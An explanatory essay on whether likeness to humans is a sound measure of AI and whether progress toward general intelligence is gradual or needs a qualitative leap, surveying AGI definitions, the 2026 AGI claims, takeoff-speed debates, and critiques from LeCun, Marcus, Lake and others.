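# Human-likeness as a measure of AI, and whether intelligence advances gradually or needs a qualitative leap

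## What human-likeness means, and what would count as a leap

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort to build machines that do what takes intelligence in people, such as understanding language, planning a journey or proving a theorem. Researchers have never agreed on a definition of intelligence. *Defining and Explorting the Intelligence Space* (Rosenbloom, 2023) cites a list of 71. Without an agreed definition, researchers have mostly measured machines against people, the one clear case of intelligence available. In 1950, Alan Turing proposed judging a machine by whether its conversation could pass for a person's, and many current tests still set a human score beside the machine's.

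People disagree about whether machines are approaching human abilities through many small improvements or need something new in kind. They also disagree about whether likeness to people is a sound measure of progress at all. Both disagreements are harder to settle because the terms are ambiguous. "Human-like" can mean that a machine scores as well as a person or that it thinks as a person does, and "leap" can mean a steep rise on a chart or the arrival of a new ability.

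### Human-level and human-like

A pocket calculator multiplies better than any person but not in the way people do, so it is well above human level at arithmetic and not at all human-like. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two properties. A system is human-level on a task when it matches or beats human accuracy, by whatever means. It is human-like when its pattern of answers resembles that of people, with similar mistakes, similar uncertainty, and roughly the variation found across a human population. A system can be human-like and still score lower than people do.

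Ying and colleagues also checked how well existing benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions with official answers) measure human-likeness. They took 30 questions from each of nine benchmarks, on topics such as irony, dark humour, moral permissibility and what one person believes about another's beliefs, and put them to 117 people recruited online. Participants rated every answer option from 0 to 100. On average, they agreed with the official answer 69.7% of the time. On a benchmark that asks whether a remark is supportive, agreement was 45%, which is worse than guessing. For example, the official answer for "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" is "unsupportive", but participants gave the remark an average of 69 out of 100 for supportiveness, with a wide spread.

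A model with a perfect score on that benchmark would be less like people than one that missed many of the questions. The finding has limited scope because Ying and colleagues deliberately chose subjects on which people differ. They accept that copying human errors may be counterproductive in mathematics or programming, where an answer is right or wrong.

An AI can also resemble a human at different levels. Ying and colleagues use a scheme that the neuroscientist David Marr published in 1982 for any system that processes information. The top level is the problem the system solves, which in practice means its behaviour, or what it outputs for a given input. The middle level is the thought process, meaning what the system represents internally and the steps it goes through. The bottom level is the mechanism, meaning the physical parts that carry out those steps. Suppose one pupil adds the numbers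 from 1 to 100 one at a time, and another pairs them into fifty sums of 101. Both pupils show the same behaviour and use the same mechanism, a human brain, but their thought processes differ.

Chatbots are plausibly humanlike only in their behaviour. They run on large language models, programs that learn to predict the next word across huge amounts of text, and their conversation often reads like a person's. In people, though, language is a distinct faculty. Patients with brain damage can lose the ability to speak or understand words and still do mathematics, play chess and compose music. Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks language models have no such clean separation between language and reasoning. If he is right, chatbots produce similar conversation through a differently organised process. They also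 run on silicon chips rather than neurons. The case isn't settled, because researchers can compare internal representations directly and may yet find likeness at the middle level.

Which level matters depends on the purpose. *Claims and Challenges in Evaluating Human-Level Intelligent Systems*, a summary by Laird, Wray and colleagues of an October 2008 workshop, separates two kinds of work. Cognitive modellers write programs to explain the human mind, so their programs should match human reaction times and error rates. A model that answers faster than people, or never makes the mistakes they make, is a bad explanation. Researchers who want human-level AI are after the full range of human cognitive abilities, and for them imitating the mind is "a tactic instead of a necessity". Laird and colleagues give the example of chess, where a competent system should be able to play, teach the game,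 comment on a match and take up variants, but need not do any of these optimally. They still regard people as often the best yardstick, but for the range of things a system can do rather than how it does them.

### Artificial general intelligence

The goal is usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI. The term mixes two things that Musser separates, the breadth of a system's abilities and their level. A calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Definitions of AGI combine breadth and level differently. The charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, describes "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", as quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025)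 requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, tested with the kinds of test that psychologists give to people. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, a foundation that runs puzzle and game tests for AI, requires the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. All three definitions set the bar at human level without requiring a human-like thought process or mechanism, although *A Definition of AGI* sorts abilities into categories from human psychology.

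The same system can count as AGI under one definition and not under another. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) examines the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. It judges the claim by several families of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim held up only under definitions based on task performance. It failed under those based on efficient learning or a balanced profile of abilities, and it could not be settled under economic definitions because evidence that AI was replacing labour was lacking. Aguilera Briones worked alone in choosing the definitions and scoring the claim against them, so the results are better treated as an illustration than as a measurement.

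This became a public argument in September 2026. OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he personally believed the company had reached AGI (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). That spring he had described progress towards AGI as "70 to 80% there" (R&D World, *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*). Three days after the launch, Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, notes that Huang had also said so in March, when the standard was an AI that could create a billion-dollar company, even a short-lived one. Huang put the odds of 100,000 such AI agents building Nvidia at zero.

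The AGI Society, a researchers' association, pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither man had given a definition or a test for the September claim. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry, asked whether Huang had a financial incentive, since OpenAI trains on Nvidia's chips. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the model impressive but said that nobody yet knew how robust its abilities were. Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, had earlier proposed ten varied tasks, including writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay and mastering a new video game within hours. They said that success on eight would be strong evidence of generality.

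The strength of the September claim depends on the definition of AGI used. The case was real by ARC Prize's standard, because Astra solved most levels of unfamiliar games in fewer moves than the median human player. But ARC Prize declined to call the model AGI because the games are closed and rule-bound. The case was weaker by OpenAI's own charter. Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of automating multi-step workflows, and OpenAI's launch materials made no formal claim to AGI. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman conceded that OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognise, and that "it hasn't played out like that at all".

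### Changes of pace, jumps and qualitative leaps

Brockman called Astra a "generational leap", and ARC Prize called it a "step-function change". Phrases like these can refer to quite different events.

A change of pace is a lasting change in the slope of a progress curve, as when a score that used to gain two points a year starts to gain four. A jump is a sudden rise in a measured score, well beyond what the earlier trend predicted. For example, OpenAI's o3 model scored 75.7% in December 2024 on a puzzle test where earlier models had gone from 0% to 5% over four years (quoted in Willison, 2024). A qualitative leap is a new kind of ability or mechanism, and it need not show up as a jump. A child who switches from counting on fingers to carrying digits has a new method, but may get more sums wrong at first.

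Whether AI progress looks gradual or sudden can depend heavily on the scale used to measure it. Suppose a firm tests an AI system once a year on a clerical job of 100 steps, in which a single wrong step spoils the whole job. The testers record how often the system gets a step right. If errors are independent, the chance of completing the job correctly is that year's rate raised to the power of 100, which is 0.91^100 in the first year.

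| Year | Single steps right | Whole jobs finished |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 0.008% |
| 2 | 93% | 0.07% |
| 3 | 95% | 0.6% |
| 4 | 97% | 4.8% |
| 5 | 99% | 36.6% |

Measured by single steps, the system improves by two points every year. Measured by whole jobs, it finishes almost none for three years, a few in the fourth and 36.6% in the fifth. An observer who extended the gain from year three to year four in a straight line would have forecast about 9% for year five, and would call 36.6% a jump. An observer who noticed that each whole-job figure is roughly eight times the one before would have forecast about 38% and seen no jump.

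Progress is "gradual" or "sudden" only on a particular measure, and a jump is a jump only relative to some forecast. Brockman made a related point to Stratechery, that progress looks like a smooth exponential from a distance and like a series of paradigm shifts from close up. Jumps are still real. For the firm, which wants finished jobs, the last two years brought a large change.

The table doesn't show whether a qualitative leap took place. In year five the system may have begun to check its own work and redo bad steps, which no earlier version could do, or it may only have become a little more accurate, as it had every year. Either change could have produced the same scores. Scores can also rise because of something outside the model. ARC Prize ran Astra on the same games in two harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that controls what it sees, remembers and can use. Astra's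 best score was 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in the other, which let it keep its earlier reasoning from one move to the next. To find a qualitative leap, researchers have to look at how a system works, or set it tasks that could not be done the old way.

### Two places to look, and four positions

Cognitive flexibility is the ability to drop a rule or approach that no longer works and switch to another, including in situations never met before. It is a natural test because a system with a large enough store of past answers can do well on familiar tasks, but that store helps much less once the rules change. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that AGI originally meant flexible competence under novelty, and that success on fixed benchmarks falls short of it. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*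 (2026) argues that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way, yet it also settles on the speed of adaptation to new tasks as a clear thing to measure. If small improvements are enough, flexibility should rise along with other abilities, but if something essential is missing, flexibility should lag behind them until that part is added.

Biological inspiration is the degree to which a system's design comes from brains or other living systems. Human brains are the only undisputed example of general intelligence, so anyone who thinks AI lacks an ingredient has reason to look for it there, and to expect designs that borrow the right things from biology to do better. Inspiration is separate from brain-likeness, which is the measured match between a system's internal activity or behaviour and recordings from brains. Copying an idea from the brain is neither necessary nor sufficient for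 a good match.

There are four main positions in the dispute. On the gradual view, general intelligence is an accumulation of many small improvements, and machines can reach it by doing more of what they already do. On the missing-ingredient view, present methods lack something essential that more scale and refinement will not supply. On the threshold view, general intelligence appears only when enough parts are in place and working together, so even good parts may produce little visible result until late. On the fourth view, likeness to humans is the wrong measure, since human intelligence occupies, in Rosenbloom's picture, one region of a much larger space of possible intelligences. This last view concerns only how to measure AI, so a person can hold it together with any of the other three.

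## The view that intelligence is built up in small steps

The gradual view combines two claims. The first is that intelligence consists of many modest parts rather than one powerful principle. The second is that it arrives through a long series of improvements, most of them useful in themselves. Some of the people discussed below hold both claims, and some hold only one.

### Many parts and no single trick

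Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, argued in his 1986 book *The Society of Mind* that a mind is made of many small processes, which he called agents, and that no agent is intelligent by itself. One of his examples was a child building a tower of blocks. An agent named Builder only switches on other agents, which find a block, get it and put it on the pile. The agent that gets the block relies in turn on agents that grasp and move. The processes at the lowest level are so simple that they need no thought. Minsky concluded that the power of intelligence comes from the variety of the agents and the ways they manage one another, not from a trick that has yet to be found.

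Minsky's account of the mind's parts leaves open how quickly intelligence grows. He credited his colleague Seymour Papert with the idea that some of the most important steps in a child's mental growth come from new ways of organising skills the child already has. From outside, a reorganisation like that could look like a leap, so someone who holds the threshold view can accept everything Minsky wrote about parts. Minsky does contradict people who expect one missing principle to make the difference.

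Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026), in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, apply a similar idea to current AI systems. They suggest that AGI may arrive as societies of AI agents that can do more together than any single model. The agents in these societies are far more capable than those in Minsky's, since each is a model that can already write and plan.

The economist Robin Hanson based an argument about the pace of AI progress on the idea that intelligence has many parts. In a long exchange of essays that began in 2008, he and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the dangers of advanced AI, disagreed about whether a single AI project could quickly get far ahead of the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought it could. Hanson thought that a capable system gets its power mostly from a large stock of tools, each good for some class of problem, and of content, meaning the facts and skills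 it has gathered. In his view, many people build up this stock piece by piece and can copy or trade the pieces, so a project that borrows from others should usually beat one that works alone.

Large language models support about half of this view. Their abilities come from enormous amounts of human writing, which is content in Hanson's sense. But training on one task, predicting the next word, produced arithmetic, translation and programming, whereas Hanson's view would suggest a separate tool for each.

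### A slightly worse version comes first

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the technique of training chatbots on human ratings and later headed safety at the US government's main AI agency, took over Hanson's side of the debate. The argument he published in 2018 needs no theory of what minds consist of. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Ease: for most things people can build, a slightly worse version is easier to build.
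2. Competition: many people are trying to build powerful AI, and they will build the worse version if it pays.
3. Usefulness: a slightly worse version is almost as useful as the full one.
4. Conclusion: someone will build the slightly worse version first, and it will already have almost as large an effect.

The same reasoning applies to the slightly worse version, which should have had a slightly worse predecessor of its own, and so on back to today's systems.

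Christiano paired this argument with a forecast about world output, which now doubles about every 25 years, or grows roughly 3% a year. He expected it to double within four years, at about 19% a year, before it first doubled within a single year. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* adds that on a chart of British output over the centuries, the Industrial Revolution looks like part of a smooth exponential curve. Christiano still gave a sudden takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

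Gradual progress can still be fast. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, expects much faster gains in AI capabilities within a year or two, as AI begins to automate AI research. His argument allows for this as long as each system has a predecessor nearly as good.

In a 2021 discussion with Christiano, Yudkowsky challenged the premise that useful intermediate versions exist. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction in 1942, its pile of uranium and graphite was nearly finished. That version was easier to build than the finished reactor, but it gave almost no power. The Wright brothers' prototypes were gliders with no engine, rather than slightly slower versions of their first powered aeroplane. An AI system with 19 of the 20 ideas it needs might likewise have far less than 95% of the effect of a system with all 20. Yudkowsky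 accepts that some quantity always changes smoothly on the way to a breakthrough, but doubts that it is the quantity people care about.

Christiano's answer is that a technology tends to improve smoothly on the features its makers compete over, because whoever sees an easy gain takes it. Features that nobody is working on can change abruptly. He thinks the ability to build technology could change abruptly during human evolution because evolution was not selecting for it. AI companies do compete to make their systems useful, so he expects usefulness to increase without large jumps.

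Yudkowsky's counterexample was AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, which broke the trend in playing strength with only a small amount of new technology. AlphaGo shows that a jump is possible in a field that had looked steady, but it is weaker evidence about commercial AI, since few companies stood to profit from a stronger Go program. Christiano's answer also has a weakness, because competition closes only the gaps that somebody can see, and companies can't pursue an idea that nobody has had yet.

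### Intelligence as a scale

Researchers at Google DeepMind define their goal, artificial general intelligence, in gradual steps. MIT Technology Review's *Google DeepMind wants to define what counts as artificial general intelligence* (2023) describes their scheme, Levels of AGI, which rates a system separately on breadth and performance. The five levels are emerging, competent, expert, virtuoso and superhuman. The middle three are defined by a human baseline, the score of a defined group of people on the same tasks. A competent system matches the median skilled adult, an expert one reaches the 90th percentile and a virtuoso the 99th. In November 2023 the researchers placed ChatGPT at the emerging level and no system above it.

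The boundaries between the levels are conventions, so a system that moves from the 49th percentile to the 50th becomes "competent" without any change in kind. The rating for breadth goes back to the origin of the term AGI. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had suggested the term some twenty years earlier to distinguish programs that could do many things well from specialized programs such as IBM's chess-playing Deep Blue.

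*What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026), a DeepMind essay from November, treats human ability as one point on a continuum of general intelligence that extends past human level. Mediafax's *De la inteligența artificială generală la „superinteligență*, a Romanian news report on the essay, gives one of its hypothetical examples. A piece of mental work that costs a billion dollars in computing today might cost about a thousand dollars in ten years if hardware and software keep improving at the assumed rate. A steady fourfold fall each year is enough to produce this millionfold drop.

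AI could advance in jumps even if intelligence is measured on a continuous scale. Genewein lists four routes beyond AGI: larger models and more data, better coordination among agents, AI that improves AI, and "technological paradigm shifts". Someone who thinks a new paradigm is necessary could use the same scale and expect AI to cross part of it in one jump.

The longer paper behind the essay gives the continuum a mathematical end point. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, call it Universal AI, a theoretical ideal. Two of the paper's contributors, Legg and Marcus Hutter, had proposed a formal measure of intelligence in 2007. It imagines putting a system into every environment that a computer could simulate and recording how much reward it earns in each:

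intelligence = sum over all environments of 2^(−K) × V

V is the system's average reward in an environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces the environment, so simple environments count for more. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one with a 20-bit program about one in a million. Nobody can calculate the total in practice, because no general method finds the shortest program. But the formula makes the gradualist idea exact. Under it, intelligence is a quantity that every system has some amount of, and no value on the scale separates systems that think from systems that don't.

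In *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere (TAME)*, the biologist Michael Levin (2022) takes a similar view of minds of every sort, arguing that no sharp line divides real cognition from mere mechanism. He argues that an unbroken series of ancestors connects every thinking animal to much simpler creatures, and that at no point did parents without cognition have offspring with it. Each person also began as a collection of cells and gradually became an individual. Levin draws on engineering as well, where researchers have connected animal brains to robots and a plate of neurons has learned to fly a simulated aircraft. He argues that for any proposed boundary between a being with true preferences and one with none, someone can now build a hybrid that falls in between.

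He replaces the boundary with a scale of "persuadability", which places systems according to the kind of intervention that best changes their behaviour. To change a clock's behaviour, a person has to alter its parts. A thermostat needs only a new setting, a dog can learn from rewards, and another person may respond to reasons. Researchers determine a system's place on the scale by experiment, not by what it is made of or how it originated.

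Levin's argument is strong against anyone who treats "true" understanding as a property that living things have and machines lack. It is a much weaker guide to the pace of AI progress, because a change with no sharp boundary can still be large and quick, like the change from day to night.

### Flexibility through training

Cognitive flexibility is the hardest case for gradualists because neural networks were bad at it for a long time. A neural network is a web of simple computing units that learns by adjusting the strength of the connections between them. Lampinen's *Flexibility in Neural Network Models* starts with the usual complaint about these networks. A person can play a new video game decently after a few minutes, and can then try to lose on purpose or teach the game to a friend. Networks that reached human level at such games needed about 900 hours of play and could not adapt when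 the goal changed.

Andrew Lampinen, who studies learning in people and machines, attributes neural networks' inflexibility to their training rather than their design. A network that has only practised winning one game has had no practice at switching goals. People get that practice throughout childhood, and schools exist partly to provide it. If he is right, broader tasks, richer environments and greater scale should produce flexibility without a new design.

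Broader tasks can teach a network how to learn. Scientific American's *Machine Learning Gets a Bit More Humanlike*, from 2019, explains a method that Chelsea Finn and colleagues developed in 2017. The trainers show a network five pictures of dogs, one of each breed, and test it on another dog. It usually does badly. They then wipe what it learned, but shift its starting point slightly in the direction that would have made those five pictures more useful. They repeat this many times with five cats, five cars, five hats and so on. The network gradually acquires a starting point from which five examples of anything are enough, though it never masters dogs or hats. It can then sort five species of bird after seeing one picture of each. Finn's team also gave a four-legged robot a series of tasks that involved running in different directions, and it learned to run in place, ready to set off in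 any of them.

Lampinen and the psychologist James McClelland tested networks on something closer to losing a game on purpose. The networks had to do a new task on the first attempt, using only its relation to tasks they already knew. They often scored 80 to 90%, even when the new task contradicted what they had learned.

The cognitive scientist Brenden Lake, quoted by Scientific American, objected that learning to learn still takes a great deal of background training. The network learns quickly later because of this slow early training. Lampinen partly answers the objection by suggesting that people may also have a long preparation behind them, since some of their learning efficiency could come from evolution. That makes the comparison fairer, but it does not show that the two kinds of preparation produce the same ability.

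The evidence on richer environments comes from an experiment by Lampinen, Felix Hill and others. They trained two systems on the same instructions, such as "get the red horse". One was an agent that moved through a simulated space and chose an object by walking up to it. The other saw a still image of two objects and had to pick one, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The researchers then tested both systems on combinations that neither had met in training, such as a purple horse. The walking agent scored 100%, while the image system scored above 50% but well below 100%.

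So how a network encounters its task can determine whether it handles a new combination of familiar words. The experiment doesn't isolate the cause. Lampinen suggests that the agent saw each object from more angles during training, and that it had longer to "think" before committing itself. More varied experience would support his argument about training, but extra time would not, because a designer can add it without broadening the system's training. The test was also narrow, since combining a known colour and a known shape into a purple horse is easier than dropping a rule that has stopped working.

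Lampinen's example of scale is GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020. It was trained only to predict the next piece of text, yet it could do sums, translate into French and write computer code. It had 175 billion adjustable connections, while a human brain has hundreds of trillions of synapses, so he saw plenty of room to grow. Lampinen holds that a difference in quantity can produce qualitatively different behaviour. His gradualism is therefore about design, and he can accept a qualitative leap in what a system does as long as it comes from scaling up the same design.

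The 900-hour complaint is now much weaker. GPT-6 Astra's efficient play in ARC Prize's unfamiliar games is the sort of improvement we would expect from Lampinen's argument. Whether the result also supports his claim about design depends on how much of the improvement came from broader training and how much from changes in the way Astra works, which cannot be determined from a score.

### What the view predicts, and what an average can hide

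If the gradual view is right, AI behaviour should come to resemble people's a little at a time and at different rates on different tasks, so no single test will mark the arrival of human-like intelligence. Every stage should have systems that are partly human-like. Systems should become more flexible as their training broadens, and a composite index (a single score estimated from many benchmarks) should follow a fairly smooth path.

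Christiano expects smooth progress on whatever developers compete to improve, and they compete mainly on what a system can do. Few customers pay for an AI that makes the same mistakes as a person or is unsure about the same questions. On this reasoning, performance relative to humans should improve steadily, while likeness to people in the stricter sense could change erratically or even fall as systems become more accurate. A fall in likeness would therefore not count against the gradual view.

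Critics of the view object to its smooth curves because an average can rise steadily while one ability stays wholly absent. *A Definition of AGI* gives equal weight to ten broad abilities. On its scale, GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, but both scored zero for storing new long-term memories. Under Legg and Hutter's formula, a system that failed in every environment requiring a long memory would also lose only some points from its total. But an employer who needs an assistant to learn a job over several months couldn't use a system with no lasting memory, whatever its total score.

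Gradualists can reply that an ability usually looks "wholly absent" because of how it is tested. An all-or-nothing test gives a weak skill a score of zero, just as the number of finished clerical jobs stayed near zero while accuracy on single steps was rising. They can also point to partial substitutes for missing abilities. Astra, for example, did far better at ARC Prize's games in the harness that let it keep its earlier reasoning. Keeping notes during a game is much less than remembering a year's work, but it serves some of the same purposes as memory, and the software around the model made it possible. On Minsky's account, any ability should arrive this way, as a new arrangement of parts that mostly existed already.

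The reply works for abilities that are useful even when weak. A memory that keeps half of what matters is still useful, so developers have a reason to build it and then improve it. They would have no such reason to build an ability that is useless until it is nearly complete, and Christiano's premise about usefulness fails again in that case. Gradualists would have the most trouble explaining an ability for which several generations of models scored zero on a test with partial credit, even though their developers were working hard to improve it.

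## The view that present AI lacks something essential

People who think present AI lacks something essential disagree about what is missing. Yann LeCun, who spent more than a decade leading AI research at Meta, thinks machines need to learn how the physical world works by watching it. Gary Marcus thinks they need explicit symbols and reliable reasoning. Brenden Lake, Joshua Tenenbaum and their colleagues stress causal models, and François Chollet, who designed the ARC puzzles, stresses learning new skills efficiently. Others think the main gap is that AI systems stop learning once their makers release them.

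Anyone who claims that present AI lacks something essential has to show both that current systems lack an ability and that current methods cannot produce it. A list of mistakes is some evidence for the first point but hardly any for the second, because the next model may not make them.

### A model of the physical world

Language models learn about the world from text, and LeCun thinks text leaves out most of what matters. He estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and, at roughly 2 megabytes a second, has taken in about 10^14 bytes through the eyes. That is about as much data as the training text of a large language model, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read. The child knows without reading that a cup pushed off a table will fall and that a toy behind a cushion is still there.

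Developers could train the same kind of network on video, but LeCun doubts this would work well. A language model picks the next piece of text from a fixed vocabulary, so it can assign a probability to every option. No such list exists for the next frame of a video. A system trained to predict every pixel wastes effort on details nobody could foresee, such as the movement of each leaf on a tree. LeCun instead proposes a network that reduces each scene to a summary without the unpredictable detail and learns to predict the next summary. LeCun and Manyika (2026) compare this to fluid dynamics, where an engineer may need only lift and drag, which a neural network can predict at a coarse scale without simulating the whole flow. A machine with a good coarse model of its surroundings could compare the likely results of several actions before choosing one.

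LeCun has also argued that language models are bound to go astray in long answers. If each word has a 1% chance of taking the answer off course, a 1,000-word answer has a 0.99^1000 chance of staying on course, or about 0.004%. Like the calculation for the clerical job, this assumes that errors are independent and never corrected, but current models often notice their mistakes and go back to fix them. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) writes in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that OpenAI's system took 88 hours to solve one of the most famous problems in mathematics. It would have had almost no chance of succeeding if errors accumulated uncorrected, so this part of LeCun's case has failed as he stated it.

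The part about the physical world holds up better, since a proof requires no knowledge of everyday objects. LeCun often points out that a ten-year-old can clear a dinner table and load the dishwasher at the first attempt. A system trained only on text would refute him if it could direct a robot to do the same in an unfamiliar kitchen. Success by a robot trained on video would not refute him, because he recommends learning from observation. It could still count against his proposed design if the robot's network had learned by ordinary next-frame prediction.

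### Symbols and reliable reasoning

Minsky's remark that intelligence has no single trick behind it appeals to some critics of current AI as much as to gradualists. Marcus and Davis (2021) quote it at the start of *Insights for AI from the Human Mind*, then list eleven lessons from the study of human thought. In their view, AI lacks several ingredients, the first of which is a way to represent facts exactly. A traditional program can store "Kennedy visited Berlin in June 1963" and "Berlin is part of Germany" as separate statements and derive from them that Kennedy visited Germany. A neural network spreads what it has learned across many numbers and stores neither fact separately. Marcus and Davis argue that reasoning becomes unreliable when facts are not represented exactly.

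Marcus and Davis also want AI systems to use rules that apply to anyone or anything. A person who knows what sisters are, and hears that Laura and Mary have the same parents, can work out that they are sisters without having met either. A network learns from instances, so they argue that more data widens the range of familiar cases but leaves the network just as unreliable outside it. Marcus has made this argument since 1998, as he reminded a Royal Society audience in a talk that R&D World covered. He and Davis would build in some knowledge from the start, including the idea that objects persist and move along connected paths.

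Later progress has weakened their examples. They reported that BERT, a 2018 language model, could not reliably give the number of trophies on a table after someone puts down two and adds another. Patel recalls that models still struggled to add four-digit numbers in 2023. Two years later, models reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils.

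In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus argued that much of AI's recent advance probably came from symbolic tools such as code interpreters, verification programs and harnesses. A code interpreter runs a program and returns the exact result, so a model can multiply two 12-digit numbers by writing a line of code instead of estimating. Marcus called the advance a vindication of "neurosymbolic" AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols. He was responding to a chart from METR, an organisation that measures how long a software task an AI can complete, based on the time a skilled person would need. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos had reached about 16 hours, but Marcus objected that this figure required success only half the time, which makes it a weak measure of reliability.

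He has a good case against anyone who said that bigger networks alone would be enough. But in 2021 he and Davis had asked for something else, an architecture with time, space and causality built into it. Giving a model a code interpreter is closer to giving an accountant a spreadsheet. The network learned through training when to write a program, what the program should compute and what to do with the answer. Tools also can't explain every result. OpenAI said that its experimental model at the 2025 Olympiad wrote its proofs in ordinary language without tools, though symbolic checking may have helped during training.

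Marcus's view would become unfalsifiable if every success with a conventional program somewhere in the system counted in its favour, because every AI system contains conventional programs. He could avoid this by saying in advance which tools count, so that researchers could run each model with and without them. He would be right about the source of the recent improvement if most of it disappeared without the tools, and wrong if new models without tools beat old models that had them. He does make forecasts that can fail. In the same essay, he expected Mythos to complete under 20%, and perhaps under 10%, of the jobs in the Remote Labor Index, a test built from online work. A low score would show that the model's abilities were narrow, but not that adding symbols would broaden them.

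### Causes, and learning from a few examples

Lake and Tenenbaum start from how few examples people need to learn something new. In a 2015 experiment with Ruslan Salakhutdinov, they showed people one example of a handwritten character from an unfamiliar alphabet and asked them to find the same character among 20. People chose wrongly 4.5% of the time, compared with 13.5% for a standard neural network of the day and 3.3% for a program the researchers designed for the task. The program represented each character as a series of pen strokes, which gave it a rough account of how someone had drawn it. This helped it distinguish variations that matter, such as an extra stroke, from those that don't, such as wobbles from a shaky hand.

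Lake, Tenenbaum and two colleagues turned this into a general argument in 2017. They wrote that people learn by building models of what causes what, while neural networks mostly learn patterns. A pattern-learner can discover that a falling barometer comes before a storm, but it needs a causal model to know that pushing the needle down by hand won't bring rain. More weather records of the same kind would make the pattern more precise without revealing this. A network with no causal structure built in would refute their argument if it learned a new concept from a few examples and then used it for purposes it had never practised.

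Lake has produced some of the evidence against the strong form of the claim. In 2023 he and Marco Baroni gave people a tiny invented language whose words stood for coloured circles or for operations such as repeating them three times. After 14 examples, people interpreted new combinations correctly about 80% of the time. An ordinary neural network did about as well after training on a long series of similar puzzles, each with different meanings for the words. The network had no built-in rules for combining parts, so suitable practice was enough. However, the practice was narrow, and the puzzles didn't test causal knowledge. GPT-6 Astra's quick play in unfamiliar games is broader evidence against that strong form, since a player has to find out what each action does.

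A child hears perhaps 100 million words by age 13, while developers still train models on trillions. This gap matters a great deal to psychologists who want to explain how children learn. Companies can ignore it where data is plentiful, but it becomes a problem in fields where only a few hundred examples exist.

### Learning on the job

Developers fix a model's connections before they release it. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, told a summit in Delhi that these systems are "kind of frozen" (Mathrubhumi, *Hassabis cited opportunities for AI to advance science, medicine, drug discovery*, 2026). A model can use what is in the current conversation, but the conversation doesn't change its connections.

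Scale doesn't obviously help with this. A larger frozen network knows more at release but still learns nothing lasting from use. Letting the connections change during use creates another problem, because networks that train on new material tend to lose older skills, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) illustrates the practical consequence with his own podcast, saying that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't be his video editor. A human editor is often not much use in the first week either, but becomes valuable over months by learning what the audience likes and which cuts the employer will reject.

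Richard Sutton, a pioneer of learning by trial and error, has a related complaint about language models. He wants machines that learn continually from their own experience. He remains suspicious of knowledge that designers build in by hand, and his essay "The Bitter Lesson" argues that methods that exploit computing power tend to beat methods that rely on human design. Marcus likes to cite Sutton's complaint, which came after the essay, and R&D World presents it as a conversion to Marcus's side, but the two still disagree on the central point of whether designers should build in knowledge.

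This is the best supported version of the view as a description of what current systems lack. The zero scores for long-term memory fit it, and no harness has yet turned a model into Patel's editor. It is much less clear whether present methods can fill the gap. If a model with fixed connections got steadily better at a real job for six months by keeping notes, as a new employee does, then the fixed connections would not be the obstacle.

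### The proofs of autumn 2026

Many critics have said that models trained on human text can only recombine it. In the autumn of 2026, AI results in mathematics severely tested this claim. On 8 September OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. It is one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. Only one other had a recognised solution, according to Live Science's *'Predatory behavior': Elite mathematicians clash over OpenAI's 'solution' to million-dollar math problem*. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. AI also proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the question of whether every problem whose answers are easy to check is also easy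 to solve.

If "recombine" means that a model can't establish anything people hadn't already written down, these results refute the claim. If it means only that a model combines known steps in a new order, the claim can still be true. But every proof does this, including the proofs that made human mathematicians famous, so recombination in this sense isn't a limit worth worrying about.

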